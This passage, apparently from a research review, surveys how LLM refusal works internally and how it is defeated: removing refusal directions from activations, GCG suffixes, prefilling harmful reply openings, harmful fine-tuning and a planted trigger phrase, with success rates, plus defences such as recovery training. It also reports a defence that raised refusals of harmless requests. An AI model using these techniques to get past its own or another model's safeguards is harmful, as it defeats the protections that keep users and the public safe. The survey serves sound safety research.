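Llama-2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's contains very little. Written guidelines may give a model a second way to refuse that doesn't depend on the refusal direction. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording is only part of the explanation, and that the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general. With safety guidelines in the prompt, the larger Llama-2 models still resisted most harmful requests after their refusal direction was removed.

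The last column is surprising too, because GCG succeeded about eight times as often as removing the direction on Llama-2 70B with its system prompt. Someone who can edit a model's activations should have far more control than someone who can only add tokens, as Fort's figures showed. GCG had the advantage of a separate search for each request. Even so, suffixes that work where removing the direction fails must do something besides suppress it, unless the direction was poorly estimated. Arditi and colleagues say their method of finding it was probably not the best possible.

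### Cones and kinds of refusal

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions with three properties: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves replies to harmless requests unchanged. Removing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average than removing the direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method, so part of the earlier loss came from an imprecise direction.

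The same search found many directions, which formed cones of up to five dimensions in every model the researchers tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here consists of basis directions at right angles to each other and every mixture of them with no negative weights. The researchers drew 256 mixtures from each cone and found that they generally controlled refusal, although the worst ones became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

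In these cones, removing a single mixture of the five dimensions is often enough to stop the model from refusing, so a cone gives an attacker more options than a single direction does. The extra dimensions would act as backups if an attacker had to remove all five.

Removing either of two directions at right angles to each other can switch off refusal, partly because later layers mix the two. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing one leaves the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together suppressed refusal more effectively than removing the averaged direction. This suggests that refusal has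 several partly separate mechanisms, but the researchers used the same target replies to find all the directions, so the mechanisms may be less distinct than they look.

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were clearly different but related.

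Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. At full strength, each made the model refuse almost everything, harmful or not, and only the style of refusal differed. The direction from questions that assume the model has a body made it stress that it is not human, while the direction from incomplete questions made it reply with short expressions of confusion.

Removing them was less uniform. In Gemma, no single kind's direction cancelled more than 14.1% of the refusals in a mixed test, but a direction computed from all 11 kinds together cancelled 81.1%. The projection formula suggests why, although Joad and colleagues don't make this calculation. If 11 directions all have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, their average has a cosine of about 0.74 with each one. Removing one of them then leaves

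$$\sqrt{1 - 0.74^2} \approx 0.67$$

of the part that lies along the average, which may well be enough to trigger a refusal. The figures do not all fit together, however. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse and left refusal rates of only 30% to 50% for other kinds. That is hard to reconcile with the 2% to 14% of refusals that the same direction cancelled in the mixed test on their three models.

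### Reaching the direction through text

Like the image attacks of 2023, removing a direction from the activations leaves open whether any text could have the same effect.

Arditi and colleagues examined this with one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random tokens of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly present when the requests were alone or with random tokens, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level seen in harmless requests. Each layer's attention step consists of several heads working in parallel. The eight heads that contributed most to the direction normally attend to the request, but with the suffix present they attended to the suffix instead. Ben-Tov and colleagues later found much the same with many more suffixes.

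Wollschläger and colleagues chose one of their independent directions and added a term to GCG's loss to favor suffixes that weaken it. The resulting suffixes weakened the direction considerably and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction from the activations did. So text can weaken at least one refusal direction besides the original one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that different attacks on Llama-2 weaken different attention heads among those that matter most for refusal.

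An input can suppress the refusal direction even if nobody designed it to. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a standard test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each question in two formats, the usual multiple-choice format and an open format without the options. The model gave a letter answer to many of the multiple-choice questions that it mostly refused in the open format, and it was right about as often as on questions it never refused. For the questions it mostly refused in the open format, the cosine between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in that format and under 0.04 with multiple choice, compared with about 0.03 for harmless requests.

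The request for a letter seems to compete with refusal. When the researchers disabled the heads that contributed most to the choice of letter, the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads had little effect. 5% is still low, and the results for a second model, Qwen3-8B, were much weaker. But the effect looks like a case of Wei and colleagues' competing objectives, observed inside the model.

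### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues were cautious about interpreting the direction they found. Their method finds whatever separates harmful from harmless requests on average, so the direction could represent harm or danger and lead to refusal only indirectly. If so, removing it might stop the model from detecting harm, whereas if it represents refusal itself, the model might still detect the harm and answer anyway.

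Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second possibility. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last chat marker before the reply. When a model refuses a harmful request, the activations could reflect either the harm or the refusal, so they also examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activations for the harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last chat marker, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. The earlier position therefore seems to carry information about harm, and the later one information about the coming reply. In Llama-2, the directions that Zhao and colleagues extracted for harmfulness and refusal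 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

They also tried to show that the two directions do different things. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the allowed answers. For a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

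This shows that the directions differ. It is poor evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged, because we would also expect "No" if the direction simply made refusal words more likely. In the researchers' example of a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". When a reader raised a related objection in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly. It is still unclear whether models also represent the idea of declining to answer.

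Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the models' internal signal of harm hardly changed. Some jailbreaks also left the harm signal high while lowering the refusal signal. A detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the components responsible. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept the few hundred cases in which a Llama model refused the plain request but answered the attack. Under attack, some attention heads, mostly in early layers, contributed much less to refusal, while others, mostly in middle layers, responded more strongly. Suppressing eight of the weakened heads made Llama-3-8B comply with 95.0% of harmful requests and Llama-2-7B with 81.6%, up from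 near zero. Suppressing about twenty random heads produced compliance rates of 4.0% and 10.2%.

During successful attacks, average activation in the middle layers was still 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models still represent the harm. But they measured activation along the refusal direction, which may not represent harm, and their average ignores whether each attention head pushes towards refusal or away from it. Their detector, which uses such activations and needs no training, provides stronger evidence. On one set of jailbreaks, it scored 0.907 out of 1 at separating harmful from harmless prompts using Qwen-7B's activations, compared with 0.483 when the model's own refusals were used to separate them.

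Models sometimes fail to recognize harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress the harm direction as well as the refusal direction before the reply begins, and proposes training that links the two more tightly. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 385 harmful requests in 18 languages and found failures of both recognition and refusal. Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% of translated requests in the languages with the most training text and over 70% in those with much less. In many of the less common languages, the model often complied even though a simple classifier could still use its activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than guessing when it used activations from the later layers.

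Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction taken from one safety-trained language also works in others. The same direction therefore seems to control refusal in many languages, but harmful content activates it more reliably in some than in others. The success of Ifebi and colleagues' classifier doesn't prove that the model recognises harm in any useful sense. They made each harmless request by replacing the harmful phrase in a harmful one, so the classifier might have learned to detect particular subjects rather than harm.

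*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the two failures need different remedies. A model that no longer detects the harm needs more or better safety data, while one that detects it but doesn't act on it needs a stronger connection between detection and refusal. Refusal rates are the same in both cases, and the researchers withdrew their attempt to use activations to distinguish them because the method was not reliable enough.

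A reasoning model's written reasoning sometimes includes a judgement about whether a request is harmful. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a collection of labelled reasoning texts, has one category for reasoning that acknowledges that a request is harmful but overrides the objection, and another for reasoning that argues the request is harmless. These labels are useful, but Ri and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the written argument determined the answer.

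### Whether one direction means a shallow disposition

Whether to refuse or answer is a choice between two outcomes, so a model could consider a great deal of information before making it and still represent the result in one direction. Removing that direction would be equally easy whether the decision had been careful or careless.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested what information a model uses to decide whether to refuse a request. The main experiment used OLMo-3, whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the model's activations between matched requests and measured how much refusal changed. Refusal depended mostly on a narrow signal of harm, and little on the broader moral information that the model had learned before safety training and used to judge whether an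 action was right or wrong. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgement score, which fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

This supports the view that refusal in OLMo-3 is a thin addition to a model that has learned much more. But in the same tests, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on broad moral information. Arditi and colleagues had switched off refusal in its close relative, Llama-3 8B, using a single direction. If the two Llama models are alike in this respect, refusal can be easy to remove whether its basis is narrow or broad, so we can't infer the breadth of that basis from easy removal. However, the Llama-3.1 result comes from a smaller consistency check, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether a broader basis would make refusal harder to remove.

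The inference would also cover too many traits if every trait that a model represents along a direction were as easy to delete as refusal. Earlier studies, which Arditi and colleagues cite, found directions for truth, humour, sentiment and topic, and some of these studies changed a model's output by adding such directions. But not every direction that predicts behaviour also controls it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding the refusal direction made two small models open every reply with refusal words. A direction for whether an answer would be correct, extracted from one of these models, had no comparable effect. Correctness may depend on too much of the network for one direction to control, or the direction may not have captured correctness at all, since it predicted correctness little better than the question's difficulty did. A fair comparison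 would need a trait that everyone agrees is deep and that one direction predicts as well as the refusal direction predicts refusal.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting selected weights sharply reduced models' ability to write harmful content, though they could largely still detect and explain harm. Further training on harmful examples restored most of the lost ability. If being easy to delete made a trait shallow, this ability would be shallow too, even though models learn it from an enormous amount of text.

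A more mundane explanation for the single direction is that refusals in training data tend to begin with the same few words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, works out the effect for the first token. A model scores each possible next token k by comparing its last activation with a vector **w**ₖ for that token. If p_k is the probability it gives to token k, and the refusal in the training data starts with token r, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

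$$\mathbf{g} = -\mathbf{w}_r + \sum_k p_k \mathbf{w}_k.$$

Training moves the activation against this gradient, and so towards **w**ᵣ. When every refusal starts with "I", **w**ᵣ is the same in every example, so all the examples push the activation in much the same direction. Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions across which the examples are evenly spread. For the first tokens alone, it equals 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with the same token, and 16 if sixteen first tokens are equally common. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the activations behind refusal had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

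To test whether varied refusals are harder to remove, Labunets trained copies of this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different opening tokens, and compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the refusals were less concentrated in one direction, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer of them. Because the questions were harmless, this effect came from varying the words and not from teaching the model anything about harm. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once and doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

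## Safety training that changes only the first words of a reply

Labunets traced the single refusal direction partly to training data in which refusals begin with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training has most of its effect on those words. They call safety alignment shallow if training has changed a model's behaviour mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, enough to produce a refusal. Millière used "shallow" differently, to mean a lack of moral deliberation. Such a model refuses harmful requests in ordinary tests, but it may give the whole answer if anything gets it past the opening.

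### Where the trained model differs from the base model

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their base models, which have had only the first stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far two models' probabilities for the next token differ:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p(k) \log \frac{p(k)}{q(k)}.$$

Here p(k) is the chat model's probability for token k and q(k) is the base model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the chat model gives the first one 95% while the base model gives it 5%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.95 × log 19 − 0.05 × log 19 ≈ 2.65. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities.

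The researchers paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken model and computed how far the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's at each token of the answers. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model predicts the next word much as the base model would.

This curve is weaker evidence about safety than it looks, because the decline may come from chat training in general. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that others had seen the same decline in replies unrelated to safety. The chat model also continues to differ from the base model later in the reply. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured a fall in divergence from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the first twenty tokens for Llama 3.1 8B (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, AAAI 2026). If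 the divergence stayed at 0.5, the next hundred tokens would add 50 to the total, more than the first twenty do. But these later differences apparently don't make the model stop a harmful reply it has begun.

A second experiment shows that a refusal opening alone can greatly reduce a base model's harmful replies. The Llama-2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. Qi and colleagues wrote similar phrases at the start of the base model's replies and let it continue. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests without an opening and to 2.1% when its replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The least effective opening reduced the rate to 16.4%. For Gemma's base model, the same apology reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

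Neither base model had any safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help. Safety training could therefore get most of its measured effect just by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

### Getting past the opening

Anyone who runs an open model can write the start of its reply and let the model continue, which researchers call prefilling. Qi and colleagues used the first tokens of their harmful answers as prefills for the Llama-2 chat model. The attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. This levelling off means that the model was not simply continuing whatever it had been given. An attack counted as a success only if the reply got the judge's highest score for harm, and more than two in five replies did not get that score even after forty harmful tokens.

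A bad opening can also occur by chance. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model that nearly always begins by refusing will occasionally begin some other way. An attack that samples many replies under different settings and keeps the most harmful one succeeded on 54.9% of the same requests.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, removes the refusal opening. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss was much larger on the first few tokens of the answers than on later ones, because the chat model assigned a very low probability to a compliant opening but a fairly high probability to the rest of the answer. The gradients were also larger on those first tokens, so the opening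 changed fastest.

Training on harmless data had a similar but weaker effect. After ten steps, the rate rose to 13.6% for a model trained to write database queries and 22.1% for one trained to summarise conversations. After more than six hundred steps, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the chat model had learned to start helpful replies with a stock pleasantry, which the new data lacked. The large early corrections to that habit may have disturbed the refusal openings as well. The timing fits this hypothesis, since most of the increase came in the first ten steps.

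They then tried protecting the opening of the reply during fine-tuning by penalising changes to the first five tokens heavily and changes to later tokens only lightly. After training on the 100 harmful examples, attack success was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. With the light penalty at every position, it was 86.2%, so the protection came from the heavy penalty on the first five tokens. The model still learned to summarise nearly as well as with ordinary training. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method, but someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to.

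### Why the training signal stops early

Qi and colleagues give a reason why safety training doesn't reach past the first words of a reply. When a model learns by imitating example replies, the examples contain only ordinary refusals, because people don't write examples that start a harmful answer and then refuse. When it learns from scores on its own replies, it soon opens almost every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so it gets almost no practice in abandoning a harmful answer it has started.

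An invented example shows how much this practice could matter. Suppose a model has begun a harmful answer and has the same chance r of breaking off at each further token. The chance that it is still going after n tokens is

$$(1-r)^n.$$

Let r be the chance that the model stops at each token of a harmful reply. If r is zero, every harmful opening leads to a complete harmful answer, however rare such openings are. If r is 5%, the chance that a reply continues after 50 tokens is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so a small tendency to stop is enough to end most harmful replies early if it persists throughout the reply. But if r is 0.2%, about 90% of replies are still continuing after 50 tokens.

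Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the argument about training into a theorem. The objective is the common one from the discussion of competing objectives: reduce the expected harm of replies while staying close to the base model. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished reply given its first t tokens. Young proves that the token at position t contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

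to the gradient of expected harm, where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it and θ for the model's parameters. The covariance can differ from zero only if the choice of token t affects how harmful the reply will turn out to be. If the opening has already settled that, h_t is the same whatever comes next, and the contribution is exactly zero. Young calls the last position that matters the harm horizon. On this view shallow alignment is the best solution to the problem that developers set, and better optimisation would not change it.

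The theorem assumes that a reply's opening determines how harmful the whole reply is. In practice, a reply that breaks off after one harmful sentence does less harm than a complete one, so there should be some reward for stopping. But the formula averages over the openings that the model produces. If only one reply in ten thousand starts harmfully, anything the model could learn about stopping after a harmful opening has a weight of one ten-thousandth in the average. Qi and colleagues' explanation therefore covers the case that Young's leaves open, and it doesn't require a sharp horizon.

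Another explanation is a model's tendency to continue a reply the way it began, which Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call "autoregressive consistency" in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If the base model is already nearly certain of each later word of a refusal, it has little to learn from those words. Labunets's formula for the gradient also implies this, because the gradient approaches zero as the probability of the correct token approaches 1. Lyu and colleagues prove that this kind of training leaves the model's predictions at late positions almost unchanged.

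Their measurements support a milder version. The base models' average probability for the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but only to around 0.5. At that level, training still pushes up the correct token's score half as hard as it can. Predictability can therefore weaken the training signal from later tokens but not eliminate it, and something else must explain why the model doesn't learn to stop from the signal that remains. The most likely explanation is again the content of the training data. The later words of a refusal show how to finish refusing, and a model could learn them perfectly without learning to break off a harmful answer.

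Bach and colleagues propose that early tokens get stronger gradients because they influence everything after them, while the signal for later tokens decays. This can be only part of the explanation, because the same decay should affect all training on text, yet models learn to finish long programs and proofs.

### Training a model to turn back

If models lack practice at switching to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, developers can train them to do it. Qi and colleagues made 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal came directly after the request, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests, with the chat model's own answers, to preserve its other behaviour. The table gives attack success rates for the Llama-2 7B chat model before and after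 this recovery training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, requests from the GCG paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many samples under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning that plants a secret trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% |

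The training lowered the model's general quality only slightly. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. But the protection is strongest against the attack that most resembles the training, and harmful fine-tuning still defeats it. Qi and colleagues had to start from a finished chat model because Meta had not published its safety data, and they expect that training from scratch would work better.

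Young's analysis gives a reason to expect such data to help. It adds a penalty for failing to turn back from harmful openings that someone else supplies, so the training signal no longer depends on how often the model produces such openings itself. Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution multiplies the odds of turning back by e^β, where β is the strength of the penalty at that position. With β = 4, a 0.1% chance of turning back at a given token becomes about 5%, the figure in the invented example.

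Recovery training carries over only partly to longer openings. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave models the first part of a harmful answer, from a few dozen tokens to thousands, and checked whether they refused within the next 50 tokens. After 500 tokens, a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. The recovery-trained model did better with shorter openings, having learned to recover after openings of roughly the lengths used in its training.

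The gain was also easy to lose. With openings of 100 tokens, the recovery-trained Gemma refused about 90% of the time. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it refused about 10% of the time. If the chance of refusing were the same at each of the 50 tokens, it would have dropped from about 4.5% per token to about 0.2%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training helped Llama-2 stay safe under harmless fine-tuning. After training on summaries, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time instead of 23.4%. The results are compatible because Qi and colleagues used plain requests in that test, while Zhang and colleagues used requests with a harmful opening. Harmless fine-tuning may leave the first refusal intact and still erase the ability to recover from a harmful opening.

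Lyu and colleagues let a reply start as a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point instead of at the beginning, and had the model continue. This attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Recovery training in the style of Qi and colleagues helped, but less than it did with harmful openings. After this training, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 18% to 34% of the time with insertions, depending on their length, and 4% to 21% of the time with openings.

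They then applied adversarial training to the reply. For each example, the method tries 32 insertion points, picks the one where the model is most likely to continue the harmful content, and trains the model to return to the refusal from there. This resembles the minimax problem of Mądry and colleagues, but it searches over positions in a reply instead of changes to pixels. The success rate of insertion attacks fell to between 3% and 6%, and GCG's success rate on Llama-2 fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. Harmful openings of 100 tokens still worked 21% of the time, which was no improvement on ordinary recovery training. As with images, the defence works best against the attacks that the trainer chose.

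Bach and colleagues instead penalised the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, which were mostly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. Applying the penalty as Llama 3.1 8B generated its replies cut the success of four-token harmful openings from 47.5% to 0.2%. Building it into training gave less even results against longer openings. Their success fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2 7B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen 3 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. It is odd that suppressing mostly formatting tokens should help so much. The penalty may work by pushing the model away from the base model in general, rather than because these particular tokens matter.

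### A signal of harm that outlasts refusal

Zhang and colleagues found evidence that a model can still represent the harm while it continues a harmful answer. They inserted the marker that normally starts the model's turn into the middle of such answers, and well-trained models then often refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

They also trained a simple classifier on the activations at the inserted marker. It separated harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy across several families of models, and it still worked after 2,500 tokens. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Gemma 2, it detected over 99% of harmful replies with 100-token openings. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning reduced this to about 90%.

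A classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples can find information that the model itself never uses, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence about the model's disposition. Reinserting the marker is better evidence, because it involves no extra training and the model itself produces the refusal. It suggests that safety training ties refusal to the start of a turn, and that the knowledge needed for refusal remains available elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they separated the signal of harm from the signal of refusal.

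This defence suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and can check each reply as it appears, though a few harmful tokens may reach the user before the check. Someone who runs the model at home can switch the defence off.

### How much of the other attacks this explains

Shallow alignment explains why so many automated attacks target only the opening of the reply. Recovery training weakens GCG, as this explanation implies. But it only halved GCG's success on one set of requests, which fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix does more than force the first words.

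Jailbreaks in ordinary language fit the diagnosis less well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an attack that rewrites requests in readable language succeeded on 94% of them against the recovery-trained Gemma 2, compared with 92% against the ordinary version. When a story or an excuse makes a request look acceptable, refusal fails at the first token, regardless of how far into the reply it would otherwise extend. Recovery training didn't help in this case, though it might when the harm becomes obvious as the answer goes on.

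Refusal can be fragile because it depends on few neurons, as well as because it depends on few token positions. Earlier studies found that deleting a few thousand neurons can remove refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually deleted such neurons while training the model to refuse without them. Refusal then survived the deletion of three times as many neurons as an untreated model could tolerate, and removing the refusal direction became much less effective. The models also resisted many prompt-based jailbreaks better, although their training included no jailbreaks. A model can have both weaknesses, and fixing one need not fix the other. The study did not cover harmful fine-tuning.

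### Newer models

The original experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested 50 more recent open models with 23 types of opening. They tried five versions of each type on each of 179 requests and counted an attack as successful only if two automated judges agreed. For nearly every model, at least one type succeeded on close to 100% of requests. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, did best of the six large models they highlighted, but it still failed on 75% of requests.

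The allowance of 115 attempts per request inflates these figures, so the study also ran the same number of plain requests for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests without any special opening, so the attack adds little for that model. Most of the other large models refused far more reliably unless someone else wrote the first words of their replies. For most of those six, the best single type of opening succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests with only five attempts.

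Closed models have shown the same weakness where outsiders could test it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens. The open models did worse in the same test, with several refusing less than 10% of the time after 25 tokens. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno, Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept a reply that the user has begun. This protects users of the service, but it changes the interface rather than the model, and it stops outsiders from checking whether newer versions would recover from a harmful opening.

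These tests show that the main symptom of shallow alignment is still common. None of them compares a chat model with its base model token by token, as the original definition requires, so they don't show that training changed later models as little beyond the first words of a reply as it changed Llama-2.

### Whether an early decision is a weak one

A model has to decide whether to help before it starts helping, so even a good disposition would have some of its effect concentrated in the first words of a reply. A person who has firmly decided to refuse also shows it in the first sentence. We can't tell what a decision was based on from its timing, just as we couldn't from the single direction.

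*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the influence of a reply's opening as a defence. The researchers trained models to begin each reply with a short assessment of what the user wants, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then the answer. The reward depended mainly on whether the decision was right for the last turn of the conversation, where the real request in a gradual attack usually comes. When the researchers forced the decision to "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training, which shows that the early tokens controlled the rest of the reply.

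Across five tests of harmful conversations, the average rate of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen 3 8B. Llama did much worse on attacks written by people, where its rate rose from 38.0% to 58.5%. Scores on general ability barely changed, but both models refused far more harmless requests. On one set of harmless requests designed to look alarming, Llama's refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% and Qwen's from 15.6% to 56.8%. Part of the gain in safe replies was probably a general shift towards refusal, as with the safety reasoning that Ri and colleagues studied.

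An early decision is therefore weak only when the model makes it on poor grounds or when nothing later in the reply can correct it. Recovery training adds the later correction, while Ma and colleagues improve the grounds. Their design would presumably fail against someone who can write the decision for the model, since the rest of the reply depends on a "comply" just as strongly as on a "refuse".

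## Whether larger models are harder to attack

The weaknesses might also shrink as models grow, even without changes to training such as recovery training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed about this, using image classifiers as their example. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever boundary a network learns, meaning special inputs that look typical but get the wrong answer. He doubted that anyone trying to build human-level AI would have a competitive training method that avoided squiggles a powerful intelligence could find, and he thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

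Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and so more data, to classify every small variation of an image correctly than to classify most images correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less than it seems. Christiano was talking about capacity combined with adversarial training, and Yudkowsky left room for success with an unrealistic amount of computation. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how quickly attacks get harder as models grow, and how much computation the defender needs to achieve that. For images, Bartoldson and colleagues projected that reaching human performance would take 10^30 operations, which favours Yudkowsky. In 2024 Davis leaned towards Christiano's view, because the attacks in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment fooled people as well as the network. One reader replied that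 adversarial training may only treat symptoms, and that it needs correct labels, which people may be unable to supply for the strange situations a powerful optimiser could produce.

### Classifiers of many sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured these quantities for language models. They mostly turned the models into classifiers, because a classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong and even tiny models can classify text. Among the chat models they tried, only those with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of harmful requests before any attack. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

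Four of the tasks used ordinary text: spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, and choosing the more harmless of two. Only the Pythia models did the other two tasks, which were checking whether two passwords match and saying which of two words is longer. The researchers attacked each input separately by adding a string to it. They found the string by trying random tokens, by using GCG, or by using BEAST, which built it token by token while keeping the seven most promising versions. They counted an attack as a success only if the model had answered correctly before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes would not look like a lack of robustness.

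Without adversarial training, size had no consistent effect. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and helpfulness showed no clear trend.

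When Howe and colleagues asked the Qwen2.5 chat models harmful questions, the models got steadily harder to attack as their size increased. Unlike the classifiers, these models had been through safety training, and the researchers think the larger ones had learned more from it.

Extra computation helped the attacker much more predictably than extra size helped the defender. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

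$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

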